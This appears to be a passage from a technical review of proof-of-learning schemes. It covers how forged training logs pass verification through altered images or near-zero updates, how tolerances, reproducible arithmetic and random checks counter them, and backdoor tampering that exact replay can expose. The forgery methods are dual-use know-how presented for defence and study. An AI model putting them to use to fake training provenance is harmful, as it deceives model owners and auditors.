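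Jia and colleagues had recommended checking how well the intermediate models perform, but this didn't expose the forgery either. Zhang and colleagues added suitable amounts of noise to the invented checkpoints, which made the checkpoints' accuracy rise much as it did in the honest log. The alterations to the training data are invisible in the sample images they show.

Altering 100 batches together relies on an approximation. The forger computes every gradient at the first checkpoint, whereas the verifier performs the steps in sequence, so the weights shift slightly in between. Zhang and colleagues prove that this adds an error of at most

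η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

where η is the learning rate. Here α is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. They report values of about 0.03 for α and 0.025 for β. With k = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the bound comes to about 0.036, before dividing by the distance between independent models. However, the reported values are averages, and the proof needs upper limits, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula that the approximation is good enough.

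### Two ways of counting the cost

Zhang and colleagues measure the work of forging a log in gradient computations. Each round of altering a batch takes three, and they assume ten rounds per batch. The training step itself takes one more, so a forged step takes 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step. Forging therefore takes less computation than the 78,000-step training run for logs of up to 78,000 / 31, or about 2,516, steps.

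For batches altered together, Zhang and colleagues count a gradient over 100 batches as a single computation, which raises the limit to 251,600 steps. The measured limit on CIFAR-10 was 6,000 steps. They attribute the gap to having to load the batches separately, because 100 batches did not fit in memory. Even with enough memory, their count would understate the computation, since a gradient over 100 batches takes roughly as much arithmetic as 100 gradients over one batch.

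Fang and colleagues count *forward passes* instead. In a forward pass, the model computes its outputs for a batch. A full gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so three gradient computations equal about nine. They estimate that one round takes about 43. About 40 of those are for working out how the gradient itself changes when the pixels change, an estimate they got by timing the code that Zhang and colleagues released.

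The difference can change whether forging takes less compute than training. With ten rounds per batch, a forged step would take about 431 forward passes' worth of compute, compared with three for an honest step, and forging would take less compute than training only below about 543 steps. The CIFAR-10 forgery needed about 1,000 steps to pass under all four distances, so it would have taken nearly twice as much compute as training. But the limit based on the measured times is 4,000 steps. The two limits could agree if the search usually stopped after one or two rounds, since it ends as soon as the weights move little enough, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it did.

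### The dispute over the attack

Fang and colleagues accept that forged logs can pass verification, but they criticize Zhang and colleagues for attacking a weak version of the scheme and missing its deeper faults.

They explain the failure of the single-jump method by counting dimensions, but the count alone doesn't show that the jump is impossible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, while ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights that can take almost any value, so altering one image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. However, the method alters a whole batch, and 128 images have 393,216 pixel values, more than there are weights. The better evidence against the method is that neither team got it to work.

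Fang and colleagues object that the methods that did succeed benefited from the long checkpointing interval Zhang and colleagues allowed. Rounding errors build up less over a short interval, so the verifier can use a smaller tolerance. The forger then needs gradients even closer to zero, which is hard to achieve, partly because training software adds small constants to some calculations to keep them stable. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues cut the interval from 100 steps to 10 and lowered the tolerance to match, altering the images no longer worked. They argue that the verifier can prevent the attack because it sets the interval.

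This does limit the attack, but an interval of 100 steps was not lax at the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original paper suggested saving one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. Saving one every 10 steps requires 39 times as many checkpoints, and a court can't impose that interval after training has finished.

In a blog post, Fang and colleagues also questioned Zhang and colleagues' measurements. The honest logs had errors about a tenth the size of those in the original paper, and Fang and colleagues had only been able to get errors that small by creating and checking a log on the same machine. They suspected that Zhang and colleagues had done the same, but had no code to check at that point. If they were right, the experiments don't show how well a forgery passes on different hardware. But the forgeries had to beat the honest errors, so unusually small honest errors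 made the test harder in that respect.

Fang and colleagues settled part of this in a later paper. They rebuilt the attack that alters batches separately, and it passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a tolerance of only 0.008. They also ran the code that Zhang and colleagues had since released. A team that includes designers of the scheme under attack has therefore independently replicated the main result, and there is also a clear case in which it fails.

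The remaining disagreement is about whether keeping training data secret would stop the attack. The blog post says owners can easily address the problem by publishing hashes of their training data and keeping the data itself secret. In the later paper, Fang and colleagues add that the attack did not work without training data in their unpublished experiments. However, the test with two separate halves of CIFAR-10 suggests that a forger needs only images similar to the owner's. If so, secrecy would protect a model trained on rare medical scans much better than one trained on photographs of common subjects such as cats and lorries.

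### What the attack refuted

The attack disproves the claim that forging a log takes at least as much work as training, and the premise that a forger must work either forwards or backwards. It succeeds under Jia and colleagues' assumptions about the forger, at a shorter checkpointing interval than they suggested.

Zhang and colleagues' attack with altered training data doesn't show that finding a genuine training path to a stolen model takes little compute. They call their logs stochastic spoofs, meaning logs in which every step is real. Fang and colleagues classify them as structurally correct spoofs, which fits the definitions better because the logged steps don't lead from one checkpoint to the next.

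Fang and colleagues also tried to build a genuine path by changing the data. They trained a new model on synthetic images while repeatedly adjusting those images to pull the model towards the stolen one. Progress on one of these goals tended to undo progress on the other. In another experiment, they kept the images fixed and tested whether the order of the images could steer the model. For each image in the training set, they measured whether a training step on that image alone would bring a separately initialised model closer to the stolen one. None did, either at the start of training or after 200 epochs. These failures suggest that current methods are unlikely to produce a genuine path with little compute, but they don't rule it out.

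### Attempts at a repair

Zhang and colleagues proposed two countermeasures and found problems with both. The first was to use a smaller tolerance late in training, because honest reproduction errors shrink as training settles down while the forged log's errors stay about the same. But the forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together. The second was a cryptographic proof of the whole training run, which they expected to require an overwhelming amount of extra computation. Fang and colleagues later found that a tolerance scaled to the size of each update rejects the altered-image forgery.

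Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in schemes that re-run training. Their alternative replaces the prover's data with artificial images, which the verifier constructs so that training on them would move a model along the logged checkpoints. The verifier then trains new models on those images and tests them on real ones. The new models should perform better if the log is honest, because checkpoints from honest training should contain more information about real images.

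With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest log ranked first in all six combinations of model and dataset. The new models from the honest log were between 7% and 41% more accurate than those from the best forgery. With only 100 artificial images for CIFAR-10, however, a forged log ranked first for all three models. Chang and colleagues tested logs with evenly spaced invented checkpoints. They didn't test altered images, because their verifier never sees the training data. The method only ranks competing logs, so it can't judge a log on its own.

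*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes another scheme that needs no training data. The prover divides training into stages and hides a *watermark*, a recognisable pattern, in the weights at each stage. Each watermark depends on a hash of the previous stage, which makes it hard to invent one stage without the others. The verifier checks for the watermarks without re-running any steps. In tests of two forgeries that Deng and colleagues designed, forging took 1.1 to 4 times as many resources as making an honest proof. At the lower end, a forger who became about 10% more efficient would use no more resources than an honest prover.

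The most direct defence is to settle the data before training begins. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for outsourced training. The client publishes the starting model, the dataset and the training procedure in advance, so the company doing the training can't substitute its own images. Liu and Sharma likewise give the verifier the starting weights in advance, which prevents a forger from choosing weights close to a stolen model. Su and colleagues also tested the original proof of learning against a different attack, in which the company slightly alters the gradients to change the model's answers to selected inputs. The scheme accepted manipulated training even with a checkpoint after every step, so the short checkpoint interval that Fang and colleagues recommend doesn't stop every kind of cheating.

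Nguyen and colleagues also fix the dataset beforehand, and they divide the reproduction error by the distance the weights moved in the re-run. In the earlier example, an error of at least 0.07 divided by a movement of 0.01 gives at least 7, while the loosest tolerance in their experiments was 0.84. Such a log should therefore fail even if the verifier used the altered images. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test any logs designed to pass a re-run, and their largest model had about 500,000 weights.

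## How much numerical error the verifier allows

A forged log with altered images passes because the verifier accepts any error up to a fixed tolerance. Requiring an exact match would stop the forgery, but the verifier would then reject most honest provers too, because the same training code, data and starting weights usually give slightly different results on different machines.

### Why identical training code gives different weights

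Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order in which it adds. Suppose a computer kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

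A training step contains an enormous number of such sums. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why the order of addition varies. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each calculation among thousands of threads that run at the same time, and GPUs with different numbers of cores split it differently. Threads also wait for data for different lengths of time, which can change the order. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), software libraries also choose among several programs for the same operation, partly by timing them, and these programs add in different orders.

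Fixing the order doesn't remove every difference. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that some processors calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Some also treat extremely small numbers as zero, while others keep them. Random numbers can differ too. When Srivastava and colleagues gave five types of GPU the same random seed, the GPUs produced identical numbers only for requests of up to 40,960 at a time.

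Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the seventh digit carries over and can grow. Coarser number formats, which developers use to make training cheaper, make this worse. Rhyner and colleagues found that splitting a language model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens (words or parts of words) with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

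### How large the errors are

Jia and colleagues measured these errors for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The largest error from re-running a single step from its logged checkpoint was about 0.001. Re-running all 78,000 steps continuously, with the same starting weights and batches, gave an error of 0.955.

PyTorch, a widely used training library, offers deterministic operations to reduce randomness. With these operations, the error for the whole run fell to 0.569, still more than half the distance between unrelated models. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, probably because most of its noise came from operations that the library does not control. On CIFAR-10, restarting from a checkpoint once per epoch gave a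 smaller error than the deterministic operations did, without slowing training or lowering accuracy.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish *deterministic* computations, which give the same result every time on the same machine, from *reproducible* ones, which give the same result, down to the last bit, on different machines. People often confuse the two. PyTorch's setting is meant to ensure only determinism, but a verifier whose hardware differs from the prover's needs reproducibility.

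The amount of noise varies widely between set-ups. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different types of GPU ended 1.1 apart, while models trained on the same data in a different order ended about 133 apart. The distance due to hardware was therefore less than 1% of the distance between independent models, compared with 95.5% in the CIFAR-10 run. A tolerance that suits one set-up may be far too strict or too loose for another, so Jia and colleagues tell the verifier to calibrate δ for the hardware, model, dataset, checkpointing interval and training settings.

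One suggested rule of thumb is to set the tolerance δ to the average size of a few training updates. This seems much too generous, because with a checkpoint after every step, the logged weights could change about as fast as in normal training even if the logged steps did nothing.

### Why a fixed tolerance ignores direction

Let g be the change in the weights between two logged checkpoints, and g′ the change that the verifier gets by re-running the same steps. Both changes start from the same checkpoint, so the reproduction error is the length of the difference between them. The triangle inequality, which also explains why altered images work, then gives

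‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖

If g and g′ are each shorter than δ/2, the error is below δ and the stretch passes, whatever their directions. Suppose δ is 0.10, the log records a move of 0.04 in one direction, and the re-run moves the weights by 0.04 in the opposite direction. The error is 0.08, so the verifier accepts, even though actually running the logged training would undo the progress the log claims.

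A forger can get short updates with less computation than altering images takes. Fang and colleagues pointed out that the prover also writes the training settings into the log, and that the settings alone can make every update very short, whatever the data. A forger who uses such settings can invent the checkpoints without doing any training. Fang and colleagues estimate that this takes no more computation than one forward pass per stretch, while an honest stretch of 100 steps takes as much as about 300 forward passes.

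They tested such logs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a verifier who re-ran every stretch, with a tolerance of 0.008. All the errors were well below the tolerance and smaller than those of the altered-image forgery, by a factor of more than ten on CIFAR-100.

A verifier could reject settings that look absurd, which would probably catch the crudest forged logs. But honest trainers often use very small steps late in training, so there is no obvious threshold below which a step is too small. The altered-image forgery also works with ordinary settings, so this check would miss it.

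### When no tolerance separates honest logs from forged ones

A verifier can tighten its tolerance, δ, if it is too loose. Fang and colleagues proved that for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest δ that accepts that share. They also proved that for any share of forged updates the verifier will let through, there is a largest δ that lets through no more. Both proofs use the fact that the accepted share rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as δ grows, so it passes through every value in between.

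Suppose a verifier must accept 99% of honest updates and reject 99% of forged ones, and accepting enough honest updates requires a tolerance of at least 0.03. If the verifier rejects enough forgeries at any tolerance up to 0.05, any value from 0.03 to 0.05 works. If rejecting enough forgeries requires a tolerance of 0.01 or less, no value works, because any tolerance below 0.03 rejects too many honest updates and any tolerance above 0.01 accepts too many forged ones.

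In practice, the verifier has to accept well over 99% of honest updates, because it rejects the whole log if a single check fails. This requirement raises the smallest tolerance it can use.

A rough calculation suggests that any fixed tolerance that accepts an honest log also accepts a forged log with near-zero updates. The forged log's reproduction error is about the same as the gap between neighbouring checkpoints, and the forger can shrink the gaps by adding checkpoints. If the starting weights are about as far from the stolen model as two independent models are from each other, a log with 780 evenly spaced checkpoints, one for every 100 steps of an honest run, has gaps of 1/780, or about 0.0013. Zhang and colleagues' honest log at this interval had an error of 0.033, about 26 times as large. With a checkpoint after every step, the gap shrinks to 1/78,000, or about 0.000013, while the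 honest error is about 0.001, nearly 80 times as large. Saving checkpoints more often therefore makes the comparison worse for the verifier, although it did help against altered images.

The result about forged updates also generously assumes that they follow a fixed probability distribution. A forger who knows δ, as Fang and colleagues assume elsewhere, can adapt to it, so the largest tolerance that is safe against past forgeries may not be safe against future ones.

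Tightening a fixed tolerance thus makes the method more robust but less effective, and it doesn't help against near-zero updates. To avoid these problems, the verifier has to either judge updates by something other than plain distance or reduce the noise in honest training.

### A tolerance in proportion to the update

Fang and colleagues' own repair takes the first route. They replace the fixed tolerance with

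δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a constant. A short update now gets a small tolerance. In the example with opposite moves of 0.04, and with α set to 1, the tolerance is 0.04 and the error is 0.08, so the verifier rejects. If the logged steps barely move the weights, the tolerance is close to zero, and any real gap between the checkpoints exceeds it.

The rule also limits the angle between the two updates. Let a be the length of the shorter update, b the length of the longer one and θ the angle between them. With α = 1, the cosine rule turns the test into

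a² + b² − 2ab cos θ < a²

which simplifies to cos θ > b/2a. Since b is at least as large as a, the cosine must be more than 1/2, so the angle must be less than 60 degrees. And since a cosine is never more than 1, the longer update must be less than twice as long as the shorter. A smaller α is stricter. At 0.5 the largest angle is about 29 degrees, and at 0.1 it is just under 6. By similar geometry, the loosest tolerance that Nguyen and colleagues used, 0.84 times the length of the re-run update, allows about 57 degrees.

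An invented update with no relation to the logged training would fail the 60-degree limit, because two directions picked at random in a space with 270,000 dimensions are almost always very close to perpendicular. A forger who knows roughly where the genuine update points has more freedom. An update just under 60 degrees from the genuine one still has about 87% of its length perpendicular to it, in a direction the forger can choose.

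In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the rule with α = 1 rejected both the altered-image logs and the logs with near-zero updates, on both datasets. They also checked whether the rule would wrongly reject honest trainers who take very small steps. A model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

These results are encouraging, but Fang and colleagues stress that they have not proved the rule optimal. Noise depends on the prover's hardware and software, and nobody has a good enough model of it to derive the best tolerance. They also leave open whether a forger could get past even an optimal tolerance. The proportional rule probably makes forgers compute at least some real gradients to find out which way the re-run will go, which removes the main saving of the near-zero method. It is harder to say whether a forger could then use the sideways freedom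 to reach a stolen model in fewer steps than honest training takes, and the experiments did not address this.

### Removing the noise

The other approach is to make honest training exactly reproducible, so that the verifier can set δ to zero. Researchers have tried three ways: recording how the prover rounded, fixing the order of the additions, and adding without any rounding.

In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the prover and verifier both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the result of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few of the 64 bits, so the rounding usually removes them. The rounded results still differ when the two original results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, just as 2.4999 rounds to 2 but 2.5001 rounds to 3. To prevent this, the prover logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a result is near a boundary, and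 the verifier copies that choice when its own result is near the same boundary.

Rounding combined with the log gave identical weights on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The models were ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, trained further on Shakespeare for one epoch. Rounding without the log did not stop the models from diverging. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. These figures may understate the slowdown, because the baseline may already have used slower, higher-precision arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues describe the baseline only as training without rounding or writing to disk, and they list the slowness of higher-precision arithmetic as a separate limitation.

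Storage is a bigger problem. The compressed rounding log takes 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, so the roughly 78,000 steps of that run would fill about 7.5 terabytes. Saving all 23 million weights after every step, at four bytes each, would take slightly less space. The method does better on GPT-2, which has many weights but produces fewer intermediate results. The log for GPT-2 takes 20 megabytes per step, while the weights alone would take 468 megabytes.

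Nearly all of this log goes unused. The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step, out of many millions, but the prover can't tell in advance which ones. Rounding more coarsely, to 26 bits, removed the need for corrections in both experiments without lowering accuracy, though it slowed training further. A verifier may not need the log at all, but experiments on two small models are weak evidence for that.

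*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of the additions, using a software library called RepOps. The paper comes mainly from Gensyn, a company that develops systems for outsourced training. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum of products. RepOps adds up the products within each entry in a fixed order. The GPU can still calculate many entries at once, because they don't affect each other.

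The extra training time depends heavily on the hardware and the model. Training a Llama language model with a billion weights took 67% longer than normal on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the weaker T4. DistilBERT, a language model with only 66 million weights, took 258% longer on the T4 and 312% longer on the A100, partly because small matrices leave much of the GPU idle. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, Arun and colleagues tested only a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, which took 126% longer. The library worked only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs at once, using numbers with fewer bits.

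Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs stay within the extra bits, and that the rounding log is bulky. They quote 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. But Srivastava and colleagues used the version with 117 million, so the log for a large model would probably be much bigger than this figure suggests.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later extended RepOps to a cluster of machines and used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Anyone can re-run a step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get exactly the published result. They also had to fix the order of the data, because normal software divides the training text differently depending on how many GPUs share the work. For Open-1B, the random seed and the list of source files determine a single sequence of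 text, and each GPU takes its share from that sequence. According to Rhyner and colleagues, this kind of reproducibility makes training take 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

Rhyner and colleagues' own method, CertiSum, relies on the fact that the order of addition affects a sum only when the computer has to round. A computer that keeps three digits gets 88 for 12 + 35 + 41 in any order. The 4-bit numbers in their experiments have so few digits that a 32-bit running total can usually hold the sum of their products exactly. On a collection of educational web pages, this was true for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. CertiSum uses a quick upper bound to confirm that a sum fits and recalculates the sum exactly when the bound is too high. For some operations, the bound is usually too high, so CertiSum skips it and uses exact arithmetic from the start.

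Training an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps with CertiSum produced the same weights, bit for bit, on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, CertiSum made each training step 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer with smaller ones. Since 4-bit training is fast to begin with, 4-bit training with CertiSum was still up to 1.24 times as fast as the 16-bit baseline.

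| | Method | Largest model in the tests | Hardware | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Log of rounding decisions | 117 million weights, fine-tuning | Three NVIDIA GPUs | 20–40% |
| Arun and colleagues | Fixed order | 8 billion weights, partial fine-tuning | NVIDIA GPUs | 67–374% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Fixed order | 1.61 billion weights, full training | NVIDIA, Apple, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
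| Rhyner and colleagues | Exact sums | 14 billion weights (8 billion in the 200-step test of exact matching) | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–77% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because Arun and colleagues measured against ordinary 32-bit training, Open-1B against 16-bit and CertiSum against 4-bit. Still, the overhead seems to be falling. CertiSum is the most promising of the four for large models, but it applies only to 4-bit training, and 200 steps is a tiny part of a full run.

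A verifier who can use the same kind of machines as the prover, arranged in the same way, needs only determinism, which adds much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, so determinism is feasible for the largest models too. For a verifier without such machines, *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to imitate the prover's hardware by reproducing the exact results of a GPU's matrix-multiplication units on an ordinary processor. The prover could then train at full speed, while the verifier would do the extra work, presumably slowly.

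### What an exact match stops and what it leaves

If δ is zero, re-running the logged steps must reproduce the next logged checkpoint exactly. An invented checkpoint therefore fails when the verifier re-runs the steps leading to it, whether the forger altered the images or chose settings that keep the weights still. Steps that hardly move the weights become harmless, because a log made only of such steps never gets near the stolen model.

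Requiring an exact match also exposes tampering too small for any realistic tolerance to catch. Donaghy and colleagues argue that this matters most for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only with certain inputs, because a few extra training examples can be enough to plant one. In any stretch of training that the verifier re-runs, an exact match would also expose the slightly altered gradients that Su and colleagues got past the original scheme.

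Because honest weights now match exactly, their hashes match too, so the prover can also reduce storage by publishing hashes instead of checkpoints. For ResNet-20 with a checkpoint every 100 steps, 780 hashes of 32 bytes take up about 25 kilobytes, compared with 842 megabytes for the weights. The prover can regenerate the weights for a disputed stretch by re-running from an earlier checkpoint. Errors also no longer build up, so a longer interval between checkpoints doesn't make the check less precise.

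Requiring an exact match doesn't catch forgery in steps that the verifier doesn't re-run. It also wouldn't stop a stochastic spoof, a log of genuine steps that happen to lead to a stolen model, although nobody has shown how to produce one with less computation than training. Fang and colleagues tried giving the forger an invented update rule, forbidden by the scheme, that combined genuine steps to approach the stolen weights. The forger's weights moved steadily closer but were still far from the stolen ones after as much computation as honest training. A perfect replay shows only that the prover trained on the listed data, so every step still matches if that data includes examples that plant a backdoor.

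Rounding logs leave another gap, because the verifier copies some rounding decisions from the prover. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a prover who knows the verifier's GPU could choose among the models that different rounding decisions produce. They consider the danger small, since all of these models come from the right data and settings and each step has few close calls. But 25 close calls in each of 78,000 steps add up to almost two million, so the number of possible models is enormous, even if a prover could try only a few of them. Srivastava and colleagues leave the question of what properties a prover could select for in this way to future work. Fixed orders and exact sums avoid the problem, because they leave the prover no rounding decisions to make.

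Exact matching removes the conflict between accepting honest provers and keeping out forgers, but the prover needs more computing time and has to use special software from the first training step. A single hardware fault during training can also make an honest log fail. A client who outsources training can require exact matching in the contract and will want to hear about faults anyway. But in a dispute over a model that somebody trained years ago with ordinary software, the verifier still has to choose a tolerance.

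## Checking only some of the steps

A verifier learns nothing about the stretches of training it doesn't re-run, however precisely it compares weights. To save computation, it re-runs only a few stretches and infers that the rest are sound. Fang and colleagues asked what would justify this inference. They call a set of updates *representative* if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the log does. If every update in a representative set passes, the whole log is valid.

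The set of all updates is representative, but checking it saves no computation. A useful set has to be smaller, and finding and checking it must take less computation than re-running the log. Fang and colleagues assume that a smaller set exists and leave how to find one as an open problem. If a log contains exactly one invalid stretch, every representative set must include that stretch, so the verifier has to locate it without re-running the log. Fang and colleagues think a selection rule would have to account for how updates depend on each other, for example whether a later update could exist only if the earlier ones were correct.

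### Checking the largest updates

Under the original rule, the verifier re-runs the Q largest updates in each epoch, considering the size of each update by itself. This catches an attacker who simply splices a new training run onto stolen weights, because the jump between the two is far larger than any real update.

A verifier who re-runs only the largest updates can be fooled, because the prover chooses the learning rate and so decides which updates are largest. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness, and Fang and colleagues tested it with logs that contained five large, genuine updates per epoch and smaller, invented ones for the rest. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a verifier who checked five updates per epoch selected the genuine ones every time. Checking a sixth would have exposed the forgery, but a tighter tolerance or even requiring an exact match would not have, because the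 updates that the verifier re-ran were real training.

The forger only has to compute the gradients that the verifier will recompute and do some simple arithmetic to fill in the invented checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 10 steps and five checks per epoch, the forger computes gradients for 50 of the epoch's 390 steps, which is 13% of the honest computation. Under this rule, forging a log takes less computation than training unless the verifier re-runs every step.

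The experiment assumes that the forger knows Q, the number of updates the verifier checks. Forgery would be riskier if the verifier sometimes checked more updates than announced. But Jia and colleagues suggested that the law could set Q, and every forger would then know how many genuine updates to prepare. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

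### Checking at random

A prover who cannot predict a random draw cannot steer it away from the false stretches, though the draw may still miss them by chance. If a share f of the stretches is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance that it finds no false one is at most

(1 − f)ⁿ

The figures below are for a log of 780 stretches, as in the CIFAR-10 run with a checkpoint every 100 steps. A false stretch is assumed to always fail when the verifier re-runs it.

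| False stretches out of 780 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 741 |
| 8 (about 1%) | 19% | 243 |
| 78 (10%) | 88% | 28 |
| 390 (50%) | over 99.9999% | 5 |

If only one stretch is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of training that the verifier re-runs. Longer stretches don't help, because each check takes more computation. Shorter stretches help against a larger block of false steps. Re-running 200 stretches of 10 steps takes the same computation as re-running 20 stretches of 100, but it raises the chance of finding a false block that makes up 1% of the run from 19% to about 87%. The prover then has to save ten times as many checkpoints.

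Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on forged runs in which the prover stopped training early and submitted the last real checkpoint for every remaining stretch. The verifier checked 10 stretches. When the prover had skipped 10% of the training, between 31% and 49% of the forgeries passed, depending on the type of model, compared with the formula's upper limit of 35%. No forgeries passed when the prover had skipped half of the training.

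The 49% was mostly due to bad luck in the random draws. In 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed for that type of model, the verifier drew no false stretches. In the other, it checked the stretch in which training had stopped, but the prover had really computed 35 of that stretch's 50 steps, and the error of 0.58 was within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. A loose tolerance therefore weakens random checks too, because a partly false stretch can pass even when it is checked.

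### Combining the two rules

Random checks are likely to find widespread forgery but likely to miss a single false stretch. Checking the largest updates finds a single long jump, unless the forger makes enough genuine updates larger than the jump. A forger can still evade a verifier who uses both methods by keeping the false stretches few and making the genuine updates as large as necessary.

Limiting how far the weights can move in one stretch would make false stretches much harder to hide. Suppose the verifier rejects any log in which a stretch moves the weights by more than a hundredth of the distance between two unrelated models. A forger who starts that full distance from the stolen weights needs at least 100 false stretches to reach them. If the log has 780 stretches, checking 20 at random would catch at least one false stretch 94% of the time. Honest training may move faster than this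 early on, so a realistic limit would probably be looser and the gain smaller.

Zhao and colleagues outline a way to use update sizes even if the prover publishes only hashes of its checkpoints, which don't reveal how far the weights moved. The prover would add a short summary of each checkpoint, made by projecting the weights onto a few random directions, which roughly preserves distances. The hash of the finished log would determine the directions, so the prover could not prepare for them. Zhao and colleagues leave the details to later work.

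None of this does much to catch a small change in one stretch of training, such as a few altered steps that plant a backdoor. Such a change may not cause a large jump, so only the random checks can find it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, 10 checks would catch one altered stretch between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

### Drawing the checks after the prover commits

If the prover knows in advance which stretches of training will be randomly checked, it can train honestly on only those. It therefore has to commit to the log before anyone draws the checks. Su and colleagues have the prover publish one hash that fixes all the checkpoints. The draw then uses a number that doesn't exist until later, such as the hash of the next block on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. This makes random checks unpredictable, but if the rule is to check the largest updates,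 the prover can still work out which updates will be checked before committing.

In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the prover commits one epoch at a time and learns the draws as training proceeds. They point out that once all 10 draws have appeared, the prover knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest checking each stretch independently with a fixed probability, so that the prover can't use past draws to predict later ones.

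The system in *Training Witnesses* also decides separately for each update whether to check it. It turns a hash of the update's committed record into a number between 0 and 1, and checks the update if the number is low enough. Changing the record changes the number, so any rule of this kind is safe only if the prover can't compute the number privately and keep adjusting the record until the update won't be checked.

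The commitment also has to link the stretches together. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, under their protocol as described, a prover could commit stretches from one run and submit the model from another. The remedy is to check, by comparing hashes, that each stretch ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Su and colleagues address this by having the prover commit a single ordered sequence of checkpoints, from the published starting model to the returned one.

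### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues aim for *incentive security*, which means that a prover who cares only about money earns the most by training honestly. This is a weaker requirement than detecting cheating with certainty. Participants in their blockchain setting earn rewards by training models. The system assigns the random seed, the prover publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training, and a verifier then re-runs randomly chosen stages.

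Suppose training costs $100,000 and the reward is $200,000, so an honest prover earns $100,000. A prover that skips a tenth of the stages saves $10,000 but passes 10 checks only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Its expected reward is about $70,000 and its costs are $90,000, so it loses about $20,000 on average, even without a penalty. Skipping one stage in 1,000 also earns less than honest training, because it saves $100 but adds a 1% chance of losing the reward, which costs $2,000 on average.

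Zhao and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the number of checks needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of stages. With a penalty comparable to the reward, a constant number of checks is enough. They also ran experiments on small image classifiers, with 1,000 stages and a reward of twice the training cost. When provers did not have to compete for the reward, honest training was the most profitable choice even with a single check.

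The verifier's incentives are harder to get right. If cheating is unprofitable, no prover cheats, so a verifier can save money by approving every log without checking it. But once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues call this the *verifier's dilemma* and prove that no system of payments resolves it if verifiers report only "success" or "fail". In their solution, the prover trains some stages (20% in the experiments) with a different seed and keeps secret which ones. Verifiers earn money for identifying these stages, which they can do reliably only by re-running them, and lose money if their reports conflict with the majority's.

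Checking 50 of the 1,000 stages took each verifier 6.1% of the training time. Five verifiers re-ran the same 50 stages, so together they used about 31% of the training time to check 5% of the run. *SEDULity* (2025), a related design, instead has each verifier draw its own stages. If one of 780 stages is false and five verifiers each check 20, separate draws raise the chance of finding it from 2.6% to about 12%.

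Zhao and colleagues say that assigning the random seed removes the need for a tolerance, and so stops the forgeries that exploit it. But different machines can still round differently when they share a seed. For those cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest using high precision and a very small tolerance. Reproducible training software tries to eliminate the rounding differences.

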